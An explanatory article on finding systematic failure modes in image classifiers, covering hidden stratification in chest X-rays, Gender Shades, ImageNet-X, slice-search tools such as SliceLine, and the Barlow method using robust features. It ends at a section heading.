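# Finding the failure modes of vision models without a predefined list of attributes

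## What a failure mode is and why average accuracy hides it

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. A classifier with high accuracy can still repeatedly misclassify one recognisable kind of picture, a pattern researchers call a failure mode. Failure modes are hard to find mainly because nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture to check.

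The best-known case involves chest X-rays. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set "drain" or "no drain", and the team calculated the network's AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall,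 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

The overall figure looked respectable because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. These patients were already being treated and were mostly out of danger. The network did worst on untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill. This is an example of what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subsets and the model performs better on some than on others.

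Newer models still detect collapsed lungs better when the image shows a chest drain. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large pretrained networks on small collapsed lungs. The best model caught 96.7% of cases with a drain. Without a drain, all eight did no better than guessing when only a final layer was trained on top. Retraining the whole network lifted one model to 72%. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that five of six models did better on images with drains.

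The size of the gap depends on the model and on how one measures it, though. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They also split the X-rays without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain, so within each group a drain no longer distinguishes X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. That alone would narrow the gap, even in a model that relied heavily on drains. Their drain labels for the X-rays without pneumothorax came from another network, and three of the five "no drain" images they inspected did contain a drain.

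### Error rate, error coverage and slices

To see how average accuracy can hide a failure mode, suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 X-rays, 80 of which show a collapsed lung without a drain.

| Group | Images | Errors | Accuracy | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 80 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| All other images | 920 | 10 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 20% |
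| Whole test set | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 5% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size. The 80 difficult images make up 8% of the total, so if the model gets half of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by only four percentage points. If the group had ten images and the model got them all wrong, overall accuracy would fall by one point.

The last two columns follow definitions from Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. The error rate of a group is the share of its images that the model gets wrong. The base error rate is the same figure for all images under study, here 5%. Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The three are linked:

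error coverage = (group's share of the images) × (group's error rate ÷ base error rate)

For the drain-free group, that gives 0.08 × (50 ÷ 5) = 0.8. An engineer learns almost nothing from a group of two misclassified images, even though its error rate is 100%, and nothing from the whole test set, even though its error coverage is 100%. Singla and colleagues therefore look for groups that score high on both measures.

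A slice is a set of images that share some characteristic, such as photos of vintage cars. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives this example and lists "subgroup", "subpopulation" and "stratum" as synonyms. A characteristic an image may have, such as a green background or a visible drain, is called an attribute, and several attributes together can define a slice. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that classified apes with 86% accuracy but black apes hanging from a branch with only 42%. The model did better on images with only one or two of those three attributes.

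A failure mode is a describable condition under which the model errs clearly more often than it does overall. Identifying one requires choosing a baseline and deciding how large a gap counts. Rezaei and colleagues compare a slice with the average for its class, whereas *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images that have the attribute with images that lack it. In the table, the first method compares 50% with 5%, and the second compares 50% with 1.1%. A stricter threshold for the gap yields fewer failure modes from the same model and images, so a count of failure modes means little without the baseline and threshold used to produce it.

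### The discovery problem

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice discovery method as an algorithm that takes a trained classifier *h* and a set of labelled images (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where *y* is the correct class, and returns a set of slicing functions. Each function takes an image and its label and returns 1 if the image belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. The input does not include attributes such as whether a patient has a drain or whether a photo was taken at night.

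A useful group has to meet two conditions. The model must do badly on it, and it must be coherent, meaning that its images share one characteristic a person can recognise. The first condition is easy to meet on its own, because any set of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%.

Even a coherent group of errors can mislead. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, imagine a model that is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors might return only the other 10%. An engineer who saw only those photos could conclude that the model always fails on such scenes, when it usually succeeds. Identifying a failure mode therefore requires the error rate on all the images that fit the description, including those the model got right.

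### What the network computes

Most slice discovery methods work on the numbers inside a neural network. An image classifier passes the picture through many layers, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in the widely used ResNet-50). For each class, the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest total becomes the answer. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) treats a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer that people can in principle inspect, although it may hold millions of weights.

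The list of features is an embedding of the image, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions where images that the network processes similarly lie near each other. An embedding often contains information beyond the class label. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The model's answer depends only on the features, so if two subsets of a class had the same distribution of features, the model would perform equally well on both. If performance differs, their feature distributions must differ at least somewhat, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the more separable the subsets are.

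That is encouraging but may not be enough, because the argument guarantees only that images from the worse subset lie further towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. They may not form a cluster, and the embedding may not record what they have in common. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training tends to make networks ignore nuisances such as small differences in how a scanner acquired the image, and that these may cause the errors.

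In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, a vision-language model, on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of *N* image–text pairs. Training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched ones. CLIP can then classify images without being trained for that specific task, by embedding the class names and picking the one that best matches the image. It can also be used to describe a group of misclassified images, by searching for the phrase that best matches them.

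The shared space is less orderly than this sounds. Sourget and colleagues found a pronounced gap between image embeddings and text embeddings in four of their six medical models, so a phrase can be the best match for an image and still lie far from it. Distance between images is also an imperfect guide to how much they have in common. In two collections with detailed attribute labels, one of faces and one of birds, Rezaei and colleagues found that some images sharing many attributes lay far apart, while some close neighbours shared few.

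### Why slices fail

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases and grouped them by cause: rarity in the training data, a correlation that the model relies on, or wrong labels.

Models can do badly on rare slices because training minimises the average error. A slice that makes up 1% of the training images contributes roughly 1% of that average, so errors on it barely change the total. Sohoni and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary training drives accuracy on the rare subset towards zero as the subset shrinks, while a method that optimises for the worst group stays close to perfect. The effect is milder in real data. A hip-fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the femur. A model can also do well on a rare slice. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal images contained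 metal hardware, yet the model scored an AUC of 0.98 on them against 0.91 overall, because hardware is easy to see.

The chest drain failure comes from correlation. When a class and another attribute usually occur together, the model can use the attribute as a stand-in for the class, and it then tends to fail when only one of them is present. This gives two failing slices: collapsed lungs without drains, which the model misses, and healthy lungs with drains, where it raises false alarms. Singla and colleagues separate spurious features from overemphasised ones. A spurious feature accompanies the class without being part of the object, as food accompanies plates. An overemphasised feature is part of the object, like the buckle on a purse, but the model depends on it so much that it fails to recognise a purse without one. Telling the two kinds apart still takes human judgement.

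Wrong labels often cluster too. If annotators disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, for example, the labeling errors will be concentrated on hot dogs. In the bone and joint collection, a radiologist's review found that only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease had been labeled abnormal, and the model's AUC on images with the disease was 0.76. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports. Wrong labels in the test set also make some of the model's correct answers look like errors.

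The three causes overlap, and there are others. Some subsets are hard because the visible differences are slight. For example, the hip-fracture model caught only 90% of subtle fractures. Sohoni and colleagues call this inherent hardness, and rebalancing the training data cannot remove it.

### Where attributes come from, and when they get names

The oldest way to find failure modes is to have people look for them. Experts can list attributes before the search begins and label the test images for each, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. The results are easy to understand and the definitions can be agreed in advance, but labelling is slow, and any attribute left off the list goes unexamined. Singla and colleagues add that networks may respond to visual properties quite different from those people attend to. An expert can also study the model's errors directly, without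 a list. The drain problem was discovered this way, but only because a radiologist spotted the pattern.

A trained network can supply attributes instead. These derived features are numbers the network computes for every image, and people work out what they mean afterwards, if at all. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version of this, using a standard clustering algorithm to group the pneumothorax images by their features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so the method roughly recovered the radiologist's finding without drain labels. The same procedure separated almost nothing on the bone and joint X-rays.

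Language models offer a third source. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks one to suggest conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and tests the suggestions against the vision model's errors. All of these approaches can examine only the pictures in the test set, as *FailureAtlas* (2025) stresses. Image generators can produce the missing kinds of picture, but the vision model is then tested on artificial images.

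What a search can find depends more on when the attributes are named than on where they come from. Some methods first attach words to each image, then look for words or combinations of words that go with errors. The words may come from a person, a language model or, as in PRIME, an automatic tagging network, so even a method without a handwritten list can be limited to a vocabulary. The advantage is that every result comes with a description engineers can check on new images. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows very quickly and that separate tags capture relations between objects poorly.

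Other methods, such as Domino, identify a group first and name it later, so they can find patterns that nobody had listed. But the group may have no common theme, or the description may fit it badly and mislead people who act on it. Stanford AI Lab ran Domino on a standard classifier and found two groups of car images on which the model had low accuracy, interiors and racing cars. How much these failures matter depends on the application, since a company building self-driving cars may not care about interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about racing cars.

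A few methods don't require anyone to name the groups they find. GEORGE, an algorithm by Sohoni and colleagues, clusters the images of each class by their features and trains a new model to do as well as possible on the cluster where it performs worst. It cut the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average across four image tasks. An engineer who uses it may get a better model and still be unable to tell a hospital which patients the old one missed.

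## Testing with attributes that people name

The most direct search for failure modes starts from a list of attributes. People label the test images for each attribute, and a script compares the model's error rate on images with and without it. A search program can then do the same for combinations of attributes. This requires no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can test a commercial product if they can send it images.

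### Two attributes: Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Their list had two attributes, gender and skin type, and they had reasons to suspect both. A US government evaluation had found more errors on women's faces, and default camera settings suit lighter skin. Existing test collections could hardly reveal a problem specific to darker-skinned women. One of them, IJB-A, included only 22 such women among its 500 people.

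The two researchers therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin labels on a six-point medical scale. A skin label based on a photograph can easily be off by one point, so the analysis uses only two skin groups, lighter and darker.

| Group | Share of images | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
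|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Darker-skinned people | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the images and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Comparing one attribute at a time would have been misleading. Face++ was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but its 16.5% error rate on darker-skinned people overall suggests a general problem with darker skin.

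Photo quality could also have caused the gap, since the African parliaments' pictures tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African photographs, which were high quality and included both skin groups. All of Microsoft's errors on these photographs were on darker-skinned women. This is good evidence against the photo-quality explanation, but the subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a product with a true error rate of 10% would get all 27 right about one time in 17. The two researchers also warn that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data, so errors may be concentrated among darker-skinned people without skin color being the cause.

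### Sixteen attributes: ImageNet-X

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) adds human labels to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 12,000 of its training images. The labels cover sixteen factors: pose, background, colour, pattern, texture, shape, style, subcategory, partial view, smaller, larger, brighter, darker, several objects, blocked by an object and blocked by a person. Each annotator saw an image next to three typical pictures of its class, ticked every way in which it differed, and described the difference in words. Annotators ticked "pose" for about 80% of the images, which made that factor nearly useless for telling images apart, so the team used the written descriptions to choose one main factor per image.

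They then computed an error ratio for each factor by dividing the error rate on images with that factor by the overall error rate. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, was wrong on 16% of images overall. Its error ratio was slightly above 2 for texture, occlusion (something blocking the object) and subcategory (such as an unusual breed of dog), so it was wrong on about a third of the images with each of these factors.

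However, these factors explain few of the model's errors. Texture is the main factor in 283 validation images, blocking by an object in 80 and subcategory in 586. Together these make up 1.9% of the images, so with an error ratio of about 2 they account for roughly 4% of the errors. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the labels rather than in the model's predictions, because ImageNet's labels are least accurate on the same factors.

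The list was more useful for comparing models. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues applied it to 2,200 of them and found that networks with very different designs and training methods shared the same weak points.

### What labelling costs

The number of judgements is the number of images times the number of attributes times the number of workers per image. With 50,000 images, 40 attributes and three workers per image, that is 6 million judgements. At three seconds each, they would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person working full time.

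Published datasets keep costs down by using fewer annotators or asking fewer questions. ImageNet-X had one annotator per image fill in sixteen checkboxes, for a total of about 990,000 yes/no decisions. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) collected labels for 18 attributes on about 26,000 images, or some 470,000 yes/no labels, and covered only ten object classes. Labels cost more when they require an expert, as they did for skin types and chest drains.

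Labels can be reused across models, which makes the effort of collecting them easier to justify. ImageNet-X's labels were used to test 2,200 models, which works out to about 450 tick-box decisions per model. But the labels apply only to one set of images, so a hospital or carmaker would have to label its own images from scratch.

### Searching the combinations

A condition such as "hat: yes, beard: no" has two terms. With 40 yes/no attributes, the number of possible conditions grows quickly:

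| Terms | Ways to choose the attributes | Yes/no settings for each choice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 2 | 780 | 4 | 3,120 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 8 | 79,040 |
| Total | | | 82,240 |

Nobody can read 82,240 error rates, so one solution is to let the user choose which ones to see. *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021) describes TensorFlow Model Analysis, which shows a model's accuracy for each value of a feature that the user picks, such as country.

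Slice Finder, by Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, searches without being told where to look. Its authors tested it on tables of census and credit card records, but the same search works on images once each image has a row of attribute labels. For a candidate slice *S*, it compares the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are, with the average loss on all the other examples:

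effect size = √2 × (loss on *S* − loss on the rest) ÷ √(variance on *S* + variance on the rest)

An effect size of 1 means the two groups differ by about one standard deviation. Slice Finder reports a slice if the effect size passes a threshold, such as 0.4, and the gap is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. It begins with single attributes, reports those that pass, and adds another attribute to those that do not. It stops when it has found as many slices as the user requested. Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two. When they planted errors in random slices, the level-by-level search recovered those slices more accurately than the tree did, because a tree puts every example in exactly one group, so it cannot return overlapping slices.

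Slice Finder never narrows a slice that has already passed, so it can miss the worst failure. If each error in the Face++ results above counts as a loss of 1, women have an effect size of about 0.7. Slice Finder would therefore report "women" without separately testing darker-skinned women, who account for most of the errors.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, criticise this rule and search exhaustively. Their program gives every slice a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

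score = α × (slice error rate ÷ average error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all images ÷ images in slice − 1)

The user sets α, a weight between 0 and 1. At 0.95, the value in most of the paper's experiments, darker-skinned women score 2.1 on the Face++ data and women as a whole score 1.0, so the group on which the model does worse ranks higher. At 0.5, no slice can score above zero, because even a slice that held every error would have a relative error rate of only the total number of images divided by the number in the slice.

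SliceLine doesn't have to check every combination, because adding a term to a slice can never increase its size or the number of errors in it. The program uses this to calculate the highest score that any narrower version of a slice could reach, and skips all of those versions if that score is too low. It took at most 68 seconds on a census table of 32,561 rows. On a cluster of computers, it searched combinations of up to six terms in a table of 192 million rows in under 45 minutes. Tools like these make 82,240 conditions manageable, but the labels are still the main expense.

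Small slices are a harder problem. If three independent attributes each occur in 5% of images, only about six images out of 50,000 have all three. By default, SliceLine ignores any slice with less than 1% of the data. On ImageNet-X, that would exclude eight of the sixteen main factors, including texture and objects blocking the view, where the transformer did particularly badly. Lowering the limit would include them, but for a slice of 80 images with an error rate of about a third, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way.

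### What a list can miss

The usual objection to predefined lists of attributes is that they reveal only the failures somebody anticipated. The attribute behind a failure must also have a name, and workers must label it reliably.

Testing with named attributes requires people to think of the attribute in advance, but not of the failure. CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with labels for 40 attributes, such as smiling, eyeglasses and wearing a hat. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* to test whether a vision transformer recognised each picture as a person. The errors were concentrated on people in hats, and the transformer often classed pictures as "artifact", a man-made object. CelebA's creators had labelled hats in 2015, long before this test.

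Even so, several documented failures involved attributes that were on no list, such as the missing chest drains. None of ImageNet-X's sixteen factors would isolate the purses without a buckle that Singla and colleagues identified in the same collection. Sagadeeva and Boehm mention a horse detector that relied on watermarks in photographs.

To check whether their list was complete, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues asked annotators to sum up in one word how each image differed from the typical ones. Each of the 20 most common answers fitted one of the sixteen factors. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the annotators had just read it, one can learn little about rare attributes from the 20 most common words, and the question was how images differ rather than why models fail. The factors are also broad. "Grass" and "trees" both count as "background", so a model that fails only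 on grass could go unnoticed.

People can name attributes while they look at the images, so they don't have to anticipate them. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) did this in *Towards Accountable AI* for a system that captions photographs. For each of 1,000 images, crowd workers corrected the list of objects and activities that one part of the system had detected, adding what a caption should mention and removing what it should not. Every word on the corrected lists became a yes/no attribute. Workers also judged whether each caption would be satisfactory for a visually impaired user.

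The method, Pandora, then sorted the images into 30 topics and trained a small decision tree on each topic to predict which captions people would reject. People accepted 80% of the captions for baseball pictures, 59% for kitchens and 58% overall. Captions for kitchen pictures often failed when someone in the picture was standing. People preferred captions that said what the person was doing, such as cooking.

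A single tree for all topics predicted people's verdicts with 59.7% accuracy, barely better than always guessing "accepted". Using a separate tree for each topic raised accuracy to 75.6%. The attributes that matter for tennis pictures mostly differ from those that matter for other topics, which is a problem for any short list meant to cover every topic. However, the evidence for individual topics is thin because the 1,000 images are spread across 30 topics.

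Users can also report failures they encounter. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) collects people's written accounts of how or why a model failed, and presents Deblinder, a tool for grouping the accounts and checking whether the patterns they suggest are real. This approach doesn't require a list of attributes, but it can only find failures that people come across.

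The need to name each attribute is a harder limitation to overcome. Some differences between medical scanners have no everyday description, and some conditions under which a model fails are not properties of the picture. In the captioning system, the object detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, although only 3.8% contained one, and a reported cat was among the best clues to whether people would accept the caption. A list of what the photographs show could not include this clue, because it comes from the detector's mistakes. The trees that Nushi and colleagues built from the detector's uncorrected words were 78.6% accurate, slightly better than those built from the workers' corrections.

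Workers can label common, visible attributes reliably enough to reveal a large failure. Moayeri and colleagues hired only workers who passed a test, and mixed images with known answers into the work. On the images with known answers, 81% of the workers' "yes" labels were right, and the workers caught 84% of the attributes present. Suppose a model errs on 50% of the images with some attribute and 5% of the rest. If 19% of the "yes" labels are wrong, the measured error rate for images with the attribute falls from 50% to 41%, and the failure is still obvious.

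Labeling mistakes more easily hide a model's failures on rare attributes. If 1% of images have the attribute, and workers correctly label 84% of those "yes" but also label 2% of the other images "yes", about 70% of the "yes" labels are wrong. The model's measured error rate on the images labeled "yes" is then 18%.

### Why safety engineers want lists

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a driver-assistance system, these might include night, rain and pedestrians in dark clothing. Gannamaneni and colleagues point to ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, and to similar work in aviation and rail. These stress the completeness and quality of data, usually measured against such a domain.

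The developer also has to show where the system works well, which a search for the worst groups does not do. Testing with named attributes gives an error rate for every condition on the list and shows which conditions have too few test images to judge. The results are easy to act on. If a model misses pedestrians in dark clothing, engineers know which images to collect next, and they can run the same test on the new version.

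### Letting a model do the labelling

Gannamaneni and colleagues use a list of attributes chosen by people, but label the images with CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with phrases. People choose dimensions such as age or clothing colour, and the attributes within each, though language models can also propose them. CLIP picks the attribute that best fits each image, and SliceLine searches for weak slices defined by one or two attributes. People then check 60 images per attribute to estimate how reliable CLIP's labels are. Ten attributes require 600 checks, compared with the 6 million judgements in the example above.

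The checks also allow a correction. Let *p* be the share of images labelled as having an attribute that really have it, and *q* the share of images labelled as lacking it that really lack it. Let *e*₁ and *e*₀ be the measured error rates of the two groups. Each is a mixture of the true error rates with and without the attribute, and solving the two equations gives

true error rate with the attribute = (*q* × *e*₁ − (1 − *p*) × *e*₀) ÷ (*p* + *q* − 1)

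If the true rates are 50% and 5%, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.98, then the measured rates are 32% and 5.9%, and the formula recovers the 50%. When *p* + *q* is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information and the method discards the slice.

The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold. Dark or blurry pictures, for example, could easily cause both models to make mistakes.

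CelebA's human labels make it possible to check the result. The transformer recognised a person in 94.4% of the pictures, and all seven of the top slices involved hats. These are four of them, with the model's error rate measured in three ways:

| Slice | CLIP labels, uncorrected | CLIP labels, corrected | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
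| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |

Across all seven slices, the uncorrected figures were too low by 16 percentage points on average. The corrected figures were off by 10 points on average, usually too high, which Gannamaneni and colleagues consider the safer error. The seven slices included the six worst according to the human labels. The correction also removed a misleading result, since the uncorrected search had ranked "hat, pale skin" first and CLIP is poor at judging pale skin. However, all seven slices involve hats, so they are closer to one failure than to seven separate ones.

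The method also found large performance gaps in three models that detect pedestrians in street and railway scenes. On BDD100k, a collection of driving images, the worst slice contained 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected error rate of 22%, compared with 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the weak slices of both BDD100k and a second collection, Cityscapes.

These results are less certain, because the team had no human labels for the whole collection to check them against. On the railway images, the worst slice had a corrected error rate of exactly 100%, against 54% overall. Only 42% of the people whom CLIP labelled "young" in those images were young, and the correction magnifies sampling error when labels are this inaccurate. The team also left out pedestrians who appear small, partly because size would have dominated the search, so the results don't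 cover people far from the camera.

Cheaper labelling makes longer lists practical, but as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot find a weakness outside the listed dimensions. They compared it on CelebA with three methods that group images by their embeddings and need no list. The top group from Domino contained 64% of the pictures in which the transformer had missed a person, and its description was too general to be useful. The description from another method, SVM FD, included hats but not the combinations that made the errors worse. None of the three top groups overlapped much with the worst slices according to CelebA's labels. This comparison favours lists because it treats the listed attributes as the right answer. The other methods may have found real failures that CelebA has no label for, but their groups were not described clearly enough to tell.

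## Deriving attributes from an adversarially trained model

The example of purses without a buckle comes from Barlow, a method that Singla and colleagues named after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow. The method starts without a list of attributes. It treats the second-to-last layer of a trained network as a source of 2,048 unnamed attributes, picks out the ones associated with errors, and leaves people to interpret them. The attributes must come from a robust model, one trained to keep its answer when someone alters an image slightly to fool it, but this can be a different network from the one under test.

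### Why the features come from a robust model

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. The result is easy to fool, because changes to the pixels that nobody would notice can flip the network's answer. Adversarial training, a common defence, replaces each training image *x* with the most damaging version of it within a distance ρ:

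minimise over the weights: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum of loss(*h*(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ρ ]

Here *h* is the network, *y* is the correct class, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Training approximates the maximum by changing the image in several small steps that raise the loss, then updates the weights on the altered image. Barlow's robust network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with ρ = 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, moves each pixel value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

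This small change in training greatly changes how the features look. To see what a feature responds to, one can start from any image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the feature's value. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) did this for standard and robust networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. With a standard network, the value rises easily, but the resulting image often looks meaningless or much as it did at the start, because the feature responds to patterns people cannot see. A robust network has learned not to respond to small changes, so raising a feature's value takes a visible change, which usually looks like something recognisable.

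Engstrom and colleagues also adjusted one image until its features matched those of an unrelated image. For the standard network, they could get nearly identical features from two images that looked nothing alike. For the robust network, the features came close only once the first image resembled the second.

There is less evidence that people understand robust features better than standard ones. Singla and colleagues compared the two kinds by eye on five classes and did not test the difference on other people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested crowd workers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed workers example images for one unit of a network, then two new photographs, and asked which photograph activated the unit more strongly. When the examples were artificial images made to activate the unit strongly, workers did significantly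 better on a robust ResNet-50 than on a standard one. When the examples were real photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time on every network (guessing gives 50%). So robust training helps mainly with artificial images, and real photographs still help people more.

### Three views of a feature

Barlow displays each feature in three ways because any single view can be ambiguous. The first view shows the six images where the feature has its highest values. In one example from Singla and colleagues, all the top images contained sky, water and ground, and the feature could have been responding to any of them.

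A heatmap narrows this down. ResNet-50 computes each last-layer feature by averaging a coarse grid of values, one for each region of the image. Barlow takes the grid before the averaging, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and stretches it over the image, with the regions that contributed most in red. In the example, the red fell on the ground.

Heatmaps can be unclear too. For another feature, they covered a monkey's body in one image, its tail in the next and its face in a third. The last view, which Singla and colleagues call a feature attack, changes the top images in many small steps that each raise the feature's value. This exaggerates whatever the feature responds to. In the monkey images, the limbs and tails became more prominent and the background became greener. This view depends most on the robust network, because the same procedure on a standard network produces mostly noise.

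### From features to failure modes

Barlow analyses one class at a time. The user can group images by true class, to find images of that class that the model misses, or by predicted class, to find images that it wrongly assigns to that class. Each image in a group is either correctly or incorrectly classified, and has 2,048 feature values.

Barlow first calculates the mutual information between each feature and the errors, which is how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the model is wrong. It keeps the 20 top-scoring features and fits a decision tree with at most three levels of splits. Singla and colleagues keep the tree this short because people can hold only a few conditions in mind at once. Each leaf of the tree is a group of images defined by a rule. Barlow reports a leaf if its error rate exceeds the base error rate by a chosen margin and it holds more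 than a chosen share of the errors. The experiments used a margin of 10 percentage points and a share of 20%.

The purse example uses a tree with a single split. Singla and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet's training images, about 1,300 per class. Feature 1,456 best separated errors from correct answers, and it appears from the three views to respond to buckles.

| Images of purses | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
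|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature below 0.3641 | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64% |
| Buckle feature at or above 0.3641 | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 36% |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 30.9% | 100% |

The model is wrong about twice as often when the buckle feature is low. For groups of this size, the gap is far larger than chance would produce, even allowing for a search through every feature and threshold. But the leaf only just qualifies, with an error rate 10.9 points above the base rate, and the split removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about which purses the model gets wrong.

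The usual scores for a classifier are no help in judging such a tree. Both leaves have error rates below 50%, so a tree that predicted the likelier outcome would predict "correct" for every purse and find none of the errors. Singla and colleagues therefore use the average leaf error rate, which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

0.6409 × 0.4179 + 0.3591 × 0.2102 = 0.3433

The average leaf error rate is the expected error rate of the leaf containing a randomly chosen misclassified image, in this case one of the 401 misclassified purses. It equals the base error rate of 0.3085 if the split is useless and 1 if the split separates errors from correct answers perfectly. At least one leaf must have an error rate as high as the average, so a high average guarantees that the tree contains a group with a high error rate. Singla and colleagues report that deeper trees have higher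 averages, but this is partly because splitting a leaf can never lower the average on the images used to build the tree.

Other classes gave clearer results. These are five that Singla and colleagues present for the same standard network, grouped by true class, with their names for the features:

| Class | Condition | Base error rate | Error rate in the leaf | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
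| Baseball | Little stitching visible | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97% |
| Hog | No pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78% |
| Tiger cat | No close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 45% |
| Monastery | Little greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35% |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | Water present | 65.9% | 75.6% | 48% |

For baseballs, the other leaf has only about four errors among its roughly 855 images. A general list of attributes for 1,000 classes would probably not include "visible stitching" or "pinkish animal", and finding such attributes is the main advantage of deriving them from a network.

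### Spurious and overemphasised features

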